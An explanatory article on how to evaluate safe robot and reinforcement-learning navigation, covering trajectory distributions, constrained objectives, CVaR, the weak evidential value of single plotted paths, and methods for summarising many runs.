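# Evaluating safe navigation among obstacles: from single paths to aggregate evidence

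## The basic terms for judging navigation among hazards

Safe navigation means getting a robot or simulated agent from a start to a goal without harming it or anything along the way. Roboticists write planners and controllers for machines that drive, fly or walk through cluttered places. Researchers in reinforcement learning (RL) instead let an agent learn how to act by trial and error from a numerical reward, usually in a simulator. To evaluate these systems, both groups publish pictures, typically of a line bending around obstacles on a map, and numbers, such as the share of runs that reached the goal. Readers can easily conclude more from either than it supports, often because people use a few basic terms loosely.

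One room is enough to introduce them. A wheeled robot has to get from the door to a charging dock on the far side, and a table stacked with glasses stands in between. The robot can squeeze past the table, which takes 10 seconds, or go around by the wall, which takes 18. The floor is slightly slippery. On the short route a skid can send the robot into a table leg; on the long route it can skid without touching anything. (The room and its numbers are fictional.)

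### From a policy to a distribution of trajectories

A policy is the rule the robot uses to choose its next action from what it observes. It can be a hand-written program or a neural network. An episode is one run, which begins at the start position and ends when the robot reaches the goal, fails or hits a time limit. The trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in that run, and the path shown in figures is the sequence of positions in the trajectory. A layout is one arrangement of obstacles, start and goal, so moving the table half a metre makes a new layout.

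Run the same policy twice and the trajectories will differ. The robot may start at a slightly different angle, the table may have moved, the wheels may slip. Sensor noise matters too, because the policy acts on what the robot measures and not on where the robot actually is. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, write the process down in the usual way: chance draws a start state $s_0$ from a distribution $\rho_0$, the policy $\pi$ draws an action, and the physics $P$ draws the next state, over and over until the episode ends. Multiplying these together gives the probability of any particular trajectory $\tau$ of $T$ steps:

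$$p(\tau) = \rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

This holds even if the policy is not random. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the policy always picks the same action in the same state, but its runs still form a distribution because the start state varies and the motion is noisy.

A claim that a policy is safe is a claim about this distribution. He, Huang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* with two policies that both reach the goal without a collision. When they work out every action each policy could take given a small error in its observations, only one policy's possible movements stay clear of the obstacles.

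The distribution also depends on who chooses the layouts, so "safe" always means safe on layouts like the ones chosen. If the table never moves, a robot can get through by memorising "left after two metres", and will look safe until someone moves it. For this reason, Ray, Achiam and Amodei randomised the layout at the start of every episode in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

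Learned policies have one more source of chance, the training seed, which acts before the robot enters the room. This is the random number that fixes a training run, including the network's initial weights, the actions the agent tries and the layouts it meets. Two seeds give two policies from the same algorithm, and one may squeeze past the table while the other goes around. We can learn a lot about one of these policies from a thousand episodes, but very little about the algorithm. To separate variation between episodes from variation between policies, Tetteh and Fleming ran 100 episodes for each trained policy and computed each policy's statistics before averaging across policies. Their first comparison had only one to four training runs for each pairing of algorithm and task, so it covered few seeds despite the many episodes.

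### Return, cost and the budget

RL measures success with a reward at each step. Let the robot earn 30 points for docking and lose one point per second. The return, meaning the sum of rewards over an episode, is then 20 on the short route and 12 on the long one. (A robot that bumps the table carries on and docks on time.)

Cost is a separate, non-negative number for unsafe events, again summed over the episode. Here, each broken glass adds one. The designer decides what counts as an unsafe event. He et al. add 1 for every time step the robot spends closer to an obstacle than a danger distance, so their cost can accumulate without a collision.

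One way to account for broken glasses is to deduct $w$ points from the return for each one. Suppose the short route breaks six glasses per episode on average and the long route breaks none. The short route is then worth $20-6w$ and the long one 12, so the robot always takes the short route when $w$ is below $4/3$ and always takes the long one when $w$ is above it. Because average breakage jumps from six to zero as $w$ rises, a designer who would accept an average of three broken glasses per episode has no good way to get that by adjusting $w$.

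Ray and colleagues make this complaint more generally, arguing that a designer cannot work out the right penalty from a safety requirement before training. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and too large a one may stop the agent from learning anything. A fixed penalty also does nothing to keep the agent within the requirement while it is still learning. The announcement of the same benchmark, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the fare is high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that even a well-chosen penalty of 100 may not deter an agent whose estimates of future reward are wrong in unfamiliar states.

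The usual remedy is to fix the acceptable amount of harm and let the algorithm find the trade-off. A Markov decision process is the standard model behind RL, made of states, actions, rewards, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost and a budget $d$. With $R(\tau)$ for the return and $C(\tau)$ for the total cost of an episode, the task is

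$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)]\le d$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected episode cost is at most $d$. With a budget of ten glasses, the robot may take the short route every time. With a budget of three it may not, but it can do better than always going around by tossing a coin at the door. It then goes past the table in half the episodes, which gives an expected cost of exactly 3 and raises the expected return from 12 to 16. Individual episodes can go far over the budget without violating the constraint, because it applies to the average.

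Ray and colleagues list stricter variants, such as a limit on the probability that total cost exceeds some threshold, or a separate limit in every state. They also address the objection that the whole approach depends on somebody writing the cost function correctly. For example, a cost function that covers only glasses assigns no cost to running over the cat. They reply that people can learn costs from human data just as they learn rewards, and they conjecture that prohibitions carry over from one task to another better than goals do. The conjecture seems reasonable, but it does not solve the problem of hazards that the cost function omits.

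### CVaR, the average of the worst episodes

Here are the glasses broken in ten short-route episodes, in order of size:

0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 15, 40

The mean is 6, well within a budget of 10, but one episode in ten destroys 40 glasses. Tetteh and Fleming measured gaps of this kind in trained navigation policies. A common way to measure the worst outcomes is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. CVaR at level alpha is the average outcome in the worst fraction alpha of episodes. At alpha = 0.2 that means the worst two of the ten, so CVaR is (15 + 40)/2 = 27.5. At alpha = 0.1 it is 40, at alpha = 0.5 it is 12, and at alpha = 1 it is the mean of all ten episodes, 6. As alpha shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the maximum.

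The formula, in the form that Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, use, looks less friendly than the idea:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{w}\left\{\,w+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-w,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

Here $w$ is a trial threshold, unrelated to the penalty above. With alpha = 0.2 and $w=15$, only the worst episode exceeds the threshold, by 25. Averaged over ten episodes, the excess is 2.5. Dividing by 0.2 gives 12.5, and adding the threshold back gives 27.5. Setting $w=0$ gives 30 and $w=40$ gives 40, and no threshold gives a value below 27.5. The formula is useful when the worst share is not a whole number of episodes. At alpha = 0.25, it includes the worst two episodes and half of the third, which gives (40 + 15 + 2.5)/2.5 = 23.

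From here on, alpha is the share of worst episodes, so a small alpha covers only the worst outcomes. Many papers do the reverse. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999), which derived the minimisation formula for investment portfolios, uses a probability level, typically 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, and averages the losses beyond it. He et al. follow that convention and call the level alpha, so their CVaR at 0.9 covers the worst tenth. For the ten episodes above, their CVaR at 0.9 is 40, but under the convention used here it would be the average of the worst nine, about 6.7. Anyone comparing two papers should check which convention each uses before anything else.

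### Two agents, one room

Suppose a single score counts everything the robot's owner dislikes, with one point per second of travel and one point per broken glass. Assume each of the ten episodes has a probability of one in ten. The long route always scores 18, while the short route scores 10 plus the number of glasses broken. How the two compare depends on alpha.

| Alpha | CVaR, short route | CVaR, long route |
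|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | 16 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 37.5 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 18 |

An agent that minimises the average is risk-neutral, so it squeezes past the table. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes is risk-averse. If it minimises CVaR at any alpha below 0.75, it goes around by the wall. Both agents know the same facts about the floor and the glasses, and neither has made a mistake.

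However, a wide path alone is not enough to tell which agent took it. If each glass is worth two points, the short route averages 22, so the risk-neutral agent also goes around. Raising the penalty for accidents is a common way to make a risk-neutral agent cautious, but Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, warn that it can turn into "cost function hacking" and lead to irrational behaviour. They prefer to state the attitude to risk explicitly. In their thought experiment, an agency certifies robots and demands a deposit against damage. For the short route, a risk-neutral agency would ask for the price of six glasses, the most conservative agency for the price of forty, and an agency using CVaR at 0.2 for the price of 27.5.

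CVaR is also useful when the transition probabilities are uncertain. Chow and colleagues proved that CVaR at alpha equals the highest average cost an adversary can cause by changing those probabilities, so long as no trajectory becomes more than 1/alpha times as likely as before. At alpha = 0.5, the adversary can at most double the probability of any trajectory. It does the most harm by putting all the weight on the five costliest episodes, which gives the 22 in the table. So an agent that minimises CVaR also has some protection against a wrong estimate of how slippery the floor is.

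They tested this on a simulated vehicle crossing a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles. Each move cost 1, and 5% of the time the vehicle moved to a random neighbouring cell instead of the intended one. Hitting an obstacle cost 40 and ended the mission. They planned one risk-neutral route policy and one risk-averse policy with alpha = 0.11 on the correct map, then ran each 400 times on maps where every obstacle had an even chance of having shifted by a cell. The risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times and the risk-averse one 5 times. On successful runs, the average cost was 18.1 for the risk-neutral policy and 18.9 for the risk-averse one, but the real detour was probably longer than this small difference suggests. The averages seem to be discounted totals, in which each move counts 5% less than the one before, so the total for a collision-free run can never exceed 20, however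 far the vehicle drives. The test also used only one base map.

All of this applies CVaR to the total cost of an episode. *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025) notes that a planner can also apply it anew at every stage.

### Three questions about the same robot

Suppose somebody films the robot going around by the wall and docking without breaking anything. The film is enough to show that this run stayed safe, but the logged trajectory is better evidence because it also records how close the robot came to the table.

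The film is little use for judging how often or how badly the policy fails. Seven of the ten short-route episodes were spotless too, and a film of any of them would have looked just as good. Judging failure requires running many episodes on stated layouts and reporting a count of failures, a mean cost or a CVaR. A claim about the training method also requires several seeds.

Another criterion is whether the robot's caution suits the hazard. A policy can have a perfect safety record and still do badly on this criterion. Majumdar and Pavone point out that a car whose only aim is never to crash would never leave the garage. The robot that goes around by the wall takes eight seconds longer each time, which is reasonable when the table holds glasses but wasteful when it is empty. An evaluator can test whether the robot responds to the difference by clearing the table, changing nothing else, and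 seeing whether it still takes the longer route.

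## What a single plotted path shows and what it leaves open

In research papers, the counterpart of that film is a map with paths drawn on it. Usually there are at least two, one from a risk-neutral policy that passes close to the obstacles and one from a risk-averse policy that stays well away from them. Chow and colleagues published a figure of this kind for their simulated vehicle, which is useful to study because we can compare it with their 400-run test.

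### The figure and the test behind it

Three of the figure's four panels are maps of the same grid, with the 80 obstacles in yellow, and each shows the path for a different value of alpha. The vehicle starts at cell (60, 50) and has to reach (60, 2), 48 cells away. As alpha falls, the route gets slightly longer and the chance of a collision drops. The fourth panel is a histogram of costs from the 400 runs, for the risk-neutral policy (alpha = 1) and the policy with alpha = 0.11.

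The maps alone give little idea of how different these two policies are. The difference appeared only when Chow and colleagues ran each policy 20 times on each of 20 maps with shifted obstacles. One policy failed about 120 times and the other failed 5 times. Because the obstacles had shifted, this gap reflects how the policies cope with a wrong map as well as with random slips. Chow and colleagues give no failure count for the original map, the one in the picture.

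It is harder to read off what the extra safety cost. The average costs on successful runs, 18.137 and 18.878, differ by only 4%, but with the destination 48 moves away they must be discounted. Undoing the discount gives about 46 moves against 56, so the safer route is roughly a fifth longer. (This can't be exact, because 46 is below the minimum of 48. Perhaps the simulation stopped counting just short of the destination.)

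The discount also affects the shape of the paths. Hitting an obstacle on the first move adds 40 to the discounted total, but a collision after 40 moves adds only about 5. Avoiding a collision therefore reduces the total less near the destination than near the start, so the path may pass closer to obstacles near the destination. Someone looking at the line could mistake this for a judgement about which obstacles are dangerous.

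The risk-averse path is labeled "alpha = 0.11" because the algorithm produced it at that setting, but it may not come from the best policy at that level, as Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*. When CVaR is computed as the worst that an adversary can do, the vehicle should commit to a policy before the adversary responds. The algorithm of Chow and colleagues instead picks the best action in each state after the adversary has chosen, so it can report a value that no real policy achieves and return a policy that is not the best one. Hau and colleagues' counterexample has only one time step, and they proved that dividing the range of alpha more finely does not help. The failure counts are unaffected, since they come from running the two policies.

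### How much one clean path is worth

Suppose a paper prints one collision-free path from this test without saying which policy produced it. How strongly does the clean run favour the risk-averse policy? Treat the observed frequencies as the true failure rates, so 30% (in fact a little more) and 1.25%. A run picked at random is then clean with probability 0.70 under the risk-neutral policy and about 0.99 under the risk-averse one. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which is the factor by which the observation should change our odds:

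$$\frac{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{risk-averse})}{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{risk-neutral})}=\frac{395/400}{280/400}\approx 1.41$$

A reader who started at even odds should now put 59% on the risk-averse policy, which is not much better than a guess. A crash would be far more informative. It is 0.30/0.0125 = 24 times as likely under the risk-neutral policy. Clean runs do add up, and ten of them, picked at random and independent of each other, would give a ratio of about 31. (Runs on the same map are not fully independent.)

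This assumes that the plotted run was chosen at random. In practice authors choose their own figures, and they can run a policy five times and plot a run that went well. The risk-neutral policy produces at least one clean run in five attempts with probability $1-0.3^5\approx 0.998$, and the risk-averse policy does so with probability practically 1. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.002, so a clean path is almost no evidence for one policy over the other. Even a policy that crashes in nine runs out of ten has an 88% chance of at least one clean run in 20 attempts.

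Leaving a failed run out of a figure need not be dishonest. A run that ends against an obstacle after four moves is a poor illustration of how a planner works, so an author who only wants to explain the method will naturally skip it. Systematic ways of selecting trajectories can avoid this selection bias, but readers can't assume a figure used one unless the selection rule is stated.

The calculation uses only the fact that the path is collision-free and ignores its shape. A wide detour looks more cautious than a path that narrowly misses an obstacle, and anyone who knew both policies could probably tell from the shape which one had produced it. But we know that the wide route fails less often only because Chow and colleagues did the 400 runs. Without them, we wouldn't know whether the wide route was safer or led past other obstacles that the map shows in the wrong place.

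### What the line leaves out

Each of the vehicle's moves has a 5% chance of going in a random direction, so only about 9% of 48-move runs contain no random moves. We can't tell from the caption whether the lines in the figure are actual runs or the routes the vehicle would take if it made no random moves. If they are the latter, they show a case that occurs in fewer than one run in ten.

The risk-averse policy chooses each move based on a running risk level as well as the vehicle's position, as *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) explains. Here the level starts at 0.11. Bad luck raises it, which makes the vehicle less cautious, and good luck lowers it. The vehicle can therefore reach the same cell in two runs and leave it in different directions, but a single line shows only one of those runs.

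The choice of starting cell can also hide the difference between two policies. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a six-by-six maze in which the short way to the goal crosses a red cell. Each step loses the agent one point and reaching the goal earns ten, but the red cell also adds random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 30 points. A risk-neutral agent therefore takes the short way, while an agent that optimizes for its worst tenth of episodes takes the long way. Their choices differ in the starting cell, so if both agents instead started a few cells along the long way, they would trace the same path to the goal.

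A plotted path through the maze can also hide harm. Half the runs through the red cell receive positive noise and do better than expected, but their paths look identical to that of a run that lost 50 points there.

The only way to learn how a policy performs in other layouts is to test it in them. Patel and Ruszczyński (2026), in *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning*, tested their policies in 300 environments not used in training. Their simulated underwater vehicle gathers information at collection points and delivers it at transmission points, and it risks destruction at every step. The learned part of the system decides only whether to collect more or go and transmit, while an exact graph search plots the course. Any learned attitude to risk would therefore show in when the vehicle heads for a transmission point, rather than in the bends in its path.

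A plotted path also comes from one trained policy, so it doesn't show what another training seed would have produced. Luo and colleagues therefore replaced the plot with a measure of how often each method took a risk-averse path, averaged over 10 seeds. They counted a path as risk-averse if it headed for the top of the maze, reached the goal and had a length of at most 14 (the ideal long route has a length of 11).

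One of these methods, a standard one that trains only on the worst tenth of its episodes, failed to learn a reasonable policy even in this small maze. Early in training, the agent wanders in all of the worst episodes without reaching the goal or the red cell. These episodes all have the same low return, so the method gets no signal about which to imitate. A well-chosen plot could have hidden this failure. An average over seeds can also hide differences between policies. A rate of 50% could mean that every policy takes the long way half the time, or that five policies always take it and five never do.

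The plotted line also doesn't show speed. A robot that brakes at one metre per second squared needs 2 centimetres to stop from 0.2 metres per second, and 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. If it skids towards a table 20 centimetres away, it can stop in time only at the lower speed. Runs at either speed could leave the same line on the map. Marking the robot's position at equal time intervals would show how fast it was moving.

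It is also hard to tell whether a robot avoided a hazard or just happened to miss it. Readers see every obstacle on the map and may assume that the robot did too. In the simulation in *Risk-Averse Planning Under Uncertainty* (Ahmadi, Ono and colleagues, 2019), the agent's sensor only detects whether there is an obstacle in the cell it is about to enter. If its path bends two cells before an obstacle, the bend must come from the map used in planning or from chance, because the sensor could not yet have detected the obstacle. With a real robot, we would need the sensor log to know what it had detected before it turned.

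He et al. partly separate skill from luck by applying their safety check at every state along the recorded trajectories. The check covers the movements a robot could make given a small error in its observations. They report the results separately for successful episodes and for collisions. A robot that reaches the goal without a collision still scores poorly if it passed through a series of states in which a small error could have caused a crash.

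### Drawing more of the policy

Some of these gaps come from drawing only one run. Ahmadi and colleagues instead used a 10 by 10 grid with 15 obstacles and drew an arrow in each cell for the agent's most probable move. They made one map for alpha = 0.9, which they treat as risk-neutral, and one for alpha = 0.1. A reader can follow the arrows from any cell, so the figure does not depend on one chosen start.

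The policy picks its moves at random, and each arrow shows only the most likely move, whether its probability is 95% or 40%. If that probability were 80% in every cell, the agent would follow ten arrows in a row only 11% of the time. The policy also has two memory states, so the best move in a cell can depend on what happened earlier, which a single arrow cannot show.

Here too, the main evidence was a count of failures. Ahmadi and colleagues ran 100 scenarios in which obstacles and the target could shift by a cell. The policy with alpha = 0.9 failed 43 times and the one with alpha = 0.1 failed 3 times. A single randomly chosen run without a failure would therefore favor the alpha = 0.1 policy by a likelihood ratio of 0.97/0.57, or about 1.7. This result looks similar to the earlier one, but the values of alpha are not comparable because Chow and colleagues apply CVaR to the total cost of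 a run, whereas Ahmadi and colleagues apply it again at every step. It is unclear how cautious the repeated version is overall.

*Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* gives a more complete picture. In it, Olivier Lamarre and Jonathan Kelly plan simulated drives for a Mars rover. In their smaller experiment, the rover has to get past Séítah, an area of Jezero Crater. The map has four stretches where driving conditions are uncertain, and a longer route that avoids them all. On each uncertain stretch, the rover either can drive itself at 150 metres per sol (a Martian day) or needs human guidance and covers only 20 metres per sol. It finds out which when it reaches the stretch. Because the ground is similarly rocky, what it finds at one stretch also changes the odds for the others.

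Lamarre and Kelly draw two of their policies as trees, in which each branch is something the rover might find and a small map shows where it goes next. They also print the whole distribution of travel times for four policies, along with this table of CVaR values in sols:

| Policy planned for | CVaR at 1 (average) | CVaR at 0.3 | CVaR at 0.2 | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha = 1 | 27.38 | 33.60 | 38.04 | 51.37 |
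| alpha = 0.3 | 27.74 | 32.74 | 36.30 | 44.61 |
| alpha = 0.2 | 28.03 | 32.84 | 36.28 | 40.64 |
| alpha = 0.1 | 38.75 | 38.75 | 38.75 | 38.75 |

The policy for alpha = 0.3 illustrates why the tree is needed, because its opening detour would look like a wrong turn on a single plotted path. The rover begins with this small detour to look at an uncertain stretch that lies away from the goal. If the ground there is good, the rover tries the same short cuts as the risk-neutral policy. If the ground is bad, the rover heads for a different stretch and takes the long route if that is bad too.

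The numbers are just as necessary as the drawn routes, because the routes alone don't show how the two policies compare on risk. The worst case for this policy is worse than for the risk-neutral one, because the rover can find good ground first and then bad ground on all three other stretches. But this is so unlikely that the average of the worst tenth of outcomes is still lower, at 44.61 sols compared with 51.37 for the risk-neutral policy.

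### What one path can establish

The four numbers in the last row of the table are identical because, with alpha = 0.1, the rover takes the long route from the start, meets no uncertain ground in the model, and always arrives after 38.75 sols. A plot of this one path therefore shows every possible outcome. The same is true whenever the start is fixed, the map is known, and neither the policy nor the motion involves chance. One simulated run is then enough to determine whether the policy collides on that map, but only within the model. Lamarre and Kelly assume that the rover covers exactly 150 metres per sol on known ground, and a real rover would be less regular.

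A single path can still prove something when chance plays a part. If it reaches the goal without a collision, it proves that the policy can do so on that layout, which is useful to know if no one has managed it before. A path that ends in a collision can prove more. If a manufacturer claims that its robot never hits anything, one collision under the conditions of the claim refutes it. Later runs without collisions, however many, could only support the weaker claim that collisions are rare.

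Failed runs can also show what went wrong. The count of over 120 failures doesn't separate runs where the vehicle slipped into an obstacle that was where the map had it from runs where it drove as planned into one that had moved. Laying a logged trajectory over the altered map would show which happened in that run, and on which move the trouble began. If slips turn out to be the main cause, the next test should vary how often the vehicle slips. If the main cause is moved obstacles, the test should shift them further to see when the risk-averse policy also starts to fail.

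## Choosing and combining trajectories so that they represent a policy

A paper has room for only a few individual paths, so it must either show selected runs or combine them all into one figure. Readers can infer something about the policy from the figure only if they know how the runs were selected or combined.

Suppose the robot with the charging dock makes 100 runs in the same room, with the table of glasses in the same place every time. In 8 runs it passes within 10 centimetres of the table, and in the other 92 it stays further away.

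### Four pictures of the same 100 runs

The simplest rule is to pick one run at random before the runs begin. For example, the author writes down that the figure will show run 37, and then shows it even if the robot hits a table leg. An author who picked the number afterwards could draw again without telling readers. The rule is fair, but 92% of such figures would show a robot that keeps a safe distance from obstacles.

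Ten random runs do better. If each run has an 8% chance of cutting close, the probability that at least one of the ten does so is

$$1-0.92^{10}\approx 0.57$$

The chance of including at least one close pass is 58% if the author draws ten different runs from the 100 already logged. Ten paths give only a rough idea of the rate. There is a 43% chance that none of them cuts close, and a 19% chance that two or more do, which would suggest a rate of at least 20%. The figure would need 36 paths for a 95% chance of including a close pass.

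Showing the worst runs by a named measure removes chance from the selection. One such measure is the smallest clearance in each run, where clearance is the gap between the robot's surface and the nearest obstacle's. The five worst runs are then the closest passes, and they show readers where the robot starts to go wrong. But they don't show how common close passes are, since the figure could look the same whether 5 or 50 of 100 runs came close. The caption can partly fix this by giving the fifth-smallest clearance. If that was 7 centimetres, the other 95 runs all stayed at least that far from every obstacle.

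A visit map uses all the runs. It divides the floor into cells and colours each cell by the share of runs that entered it. If all eight close passes went through the same gap, the cells there show 8%. If four went by on each side of the table, each side shows 4%. The map should count each run at most once per cell, because otherwise a robot that waits beside the table for a minute would count as hundreds of visits. Printing the percentages near the hazard helps, since 8% is very faint on a colour scale that runs to 100%.

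Drawing all 100 paths as thin lines is an alternative to a summary, but people read the two differently. *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) compared them for hurricane forecasts. When a cone summarised the possible tracks, viewers could take its widening to mean that the storm was growing. Individual tracks gave them a better sense of the distribution, but they could give too much weight to a single track that crossed the place they were judging.

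A visit map also doesn't show how places are connected within a run. If the room had a second table and the map showed 8% beside each, the same 8% of runs might have passed close to both tables, or 16% might have passed close to only one. *Behavior Graphs* (Bauer, Thumm and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of this information by grouping similar stretches of many runs into behaviours, drawing each behaviour as a node, and labelling the arrows between nodes with the observed share of transitions. These shares depend only on the current behaviour, so they can't distinguish the two cases either, but a variant that draws a tree of whole sequences can.

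In their user study, 18 people examined 60 runs for each of three robot-arm tasks and decided which demonstrations to collect next. They rated the effort about 38% lower with the graph than with videos, and the quality of their decisions did not reliably differ. By default, the tree leaves out branches that fewer than 2% of runs followed. This matters a lot for safety because, with 60 runs, the tree would omit a failure that happened once on a branch of its own.

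### Hard layouts and typical runs

If the table moves between runs, the author can sample by layout difficulty. Difficulty should be defined by a feature of the layout, such as the width of its narrowest gap, and the author should fix the groups before seeing any results. Suppose 20 of the 100 layouts have a narrow gap and account for 7 of the 8 close passes. Drawing five runs from those 20 and five from the other 80 raises the chance of including a close pass from 58% to 92%.

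However, the figure now exaggerates the problem, because on average 18% of its paths would be close passes, against a true rate of 8%. To recover the true rate, the author has to weight each group's rate by its share of the layouts, which gives $0.2\times 35\%+0.8\times 1.25\%=8\%$.

Authors often want to show a typical run as well, and they need to define "typical". In the ten short-route episodes described earlier, the mean was 6 broken glasses, and the run closest to it broke five. The median run, however, broke none, like most of the others.

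A median path can also be chosen by its shape. *Spatiotemporal Detection and Uncertainty Visualization of Atmospheric Blocking Events* (2026) describes the median of a set of weather contours as the curve that lies inside the largest share of the regions between pairs of curves. *Trajectory Functional Boxplots* (2019) ranks trajectories in a similar way and draws the median, bands for the central 25%, 50% and 75%, and the outliers separately.

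The median run represents the policy better than an average of positions because it is always a real run. If half the runs pass the table on the left and half on the right, the average path goes through the table. The bands are still misleading, because the region between a left-hand and a right-hand run includes the table. Outliers are unusual runs but not necessarily dangerous ones, so a very wide detour may count as an outlier.

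### HIGHLIGHTS and the moments that matter

Most of a run is uneventful, so some researchers select short clips instead of whole runs. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, pick the states in which the agent's choice of action matters most. They start from its Q-values, where $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's own estimate of the future reward if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. The importance of a state is the gap between the best and the worst action:

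$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

Beside the table, the robot might expect 12 points for steering away and −20 for driving on, so the importance is 32. On empty floor the estimates might be 12 and 11, and the importance is 1. With the settings that Amir and Amir used, the algorithm works like this:

1. Run the agent in simulation and compute the importance of each state it reaches.
2. If the summary has fewer than five clips, add one for this state. If it already has five, add one only if the state is more important than the least important of the five, which then drops out.
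3. Fill the clip with 40 consecutive states, including 10 after the important one.
4. Consider no new clip for the next 50 states, so that clips don't overlap. Stop after 50 simulations.

As a side effect, the fourth step can leave out the moment when the robot comes closest to a collision. If a clip starts as the robot approaches the table and that moment comes 20 states later, it falls outside the clip and doesn't get one of its own.

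A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary, rather than with the least important one. This makes the summary less likely to fill up with near-identical events, such as five scrapes past the same table leg.

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. The agents scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Forty participants watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, earning 10 cents for each correct choice. Their odds of choosing the better agent were 12 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with the first clips from each agent's play, and 2.4 times higher than with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only for the pair trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes.

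The opening clips misled people most when the agents differed most. Amir and Amir suspect this was because the best agent took more risks early on. One participant predicted that its "risky turns" would end the game. The start of a robot's run could mislead readers in the same way.

In a second experiment with 48 participants, the odds of a correct choice between the two weakest agents were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with plain HIGHLIGHTS. The two methods did not differ significantly for the other pairs. In both experiments, participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

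### Showing where two policies part

Separate summaries are less useful for comparing two good agents, because both may treat the same states as important and act alike in them. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, therefore look for states where the agents would act differently. Their algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, has one agent lead and queries the other for its action at every step:

1. When the two actions differ, save the state and let the second agent take over for a few steps (5 in one test, 10 in another).
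2. Record where it ends up, rewind to the saved state, and continue with the leader.
3. After ten simulations, score each disagreement by how far apart the two agents ended up in value.
4. Keep the five highest-scoring disagreements that don't overlap too much, then swap the roles and repeat.

The score in the third step is $|V(s_1)-V(s_2)|$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the states the two agents reached. $V$ adds both agents' estimates of a state's value, after rescaling each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1. A disagreement scores highly if both agents rate one final state as good and the other as bad. A disagreement over whether to overtake a car on the left or the right scores close to zero if both agents end up in the same place.

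A risk-neutral and a risk-averse robot in the room differ most obviously at the door. However, a ten-step clip may end before either robot reaches the table or the wall. The score then depends entirely on what the robots predict will happen next.

Amitai and Amir had 74 people compare three agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. One group saw HIGHLIGHTS and the other saw DISAGREEMENTS. The DISAGREEMENTS group picked the better agent significantly more often for all three pairs. Many participants in the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed its frog hopping back and forth between logs. The true ranking of the two weaker agents is a little uncertain because it is based on average scores of 55,000 and 50,000 over only ten games each.

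Results were weaker in a second study, in which 45 people watched simulated cars and judged which traits each one favoured. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS for one pair of cars, but mostly because of a coincidence. All five HIGHLIGHTS clips of a car trained to keep its distance happened to show it in the bottom lane, so it looked like a car trained to drive there. Coincidences like this can easily mislead viewers when a summary has only five clips.

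In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) chose whole layouts, rather than single moments, to show how two policies differ. Their agent collects coloured balls on a grid with lava tiles. Participants corrected the agent's actions, and the system proposed a new policy. Most participants then watched the old and new policies side by side before accepting or rejecting the change. Depending on their group, they saw the board where they had just corrected the agent, a random board, or the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no comparison. The analysis covered 280 people.

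When the new policy was worse on average over 18 boards, participants chose correctly 72.7% of the time with the high-contrast board and 42.0% with the board they had corrected. When they were judging only the corrected board and the new policy was better, they chose correctly 89.8% of the time with that board and 77.7% with the high-contrast one. The best selection rule therefore depends on whether the reader wants to judge one layout or the policy in general. Participants were about equally satisfied with all three displays, so their ratings would not have shown which one helped them choose.

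### Unfamiliar hazards and missing frequencies

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) criticises policy summaries for being evaluated only with user studies. This criticism is reasonable because a study with familiar hazards cannot show what a summary leaves out when the hazard is new.

Suppose the robot has never encountered an open stairwell. At the edge, its estimates are 12 points for driving on and 11 for turning away, so HIGHLIGHTS scores the moment's importance as 1 and leaves it out. DISAGREEMENTS records nothing if neither robot has learned about stairwells, because both drive on. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may fail to recognise important states and suggest combining the estimates of several agents, but that would not help if all of them trained in the same rooms.

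It is safer to rank moments by a measured quantity, such as clearance, or by the actual score, as Solomon and colleagues did with their boards. Another option, from *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), is to show the states the agent visits least often. These are a sensible place to look for hazards the agent doesn't understand.

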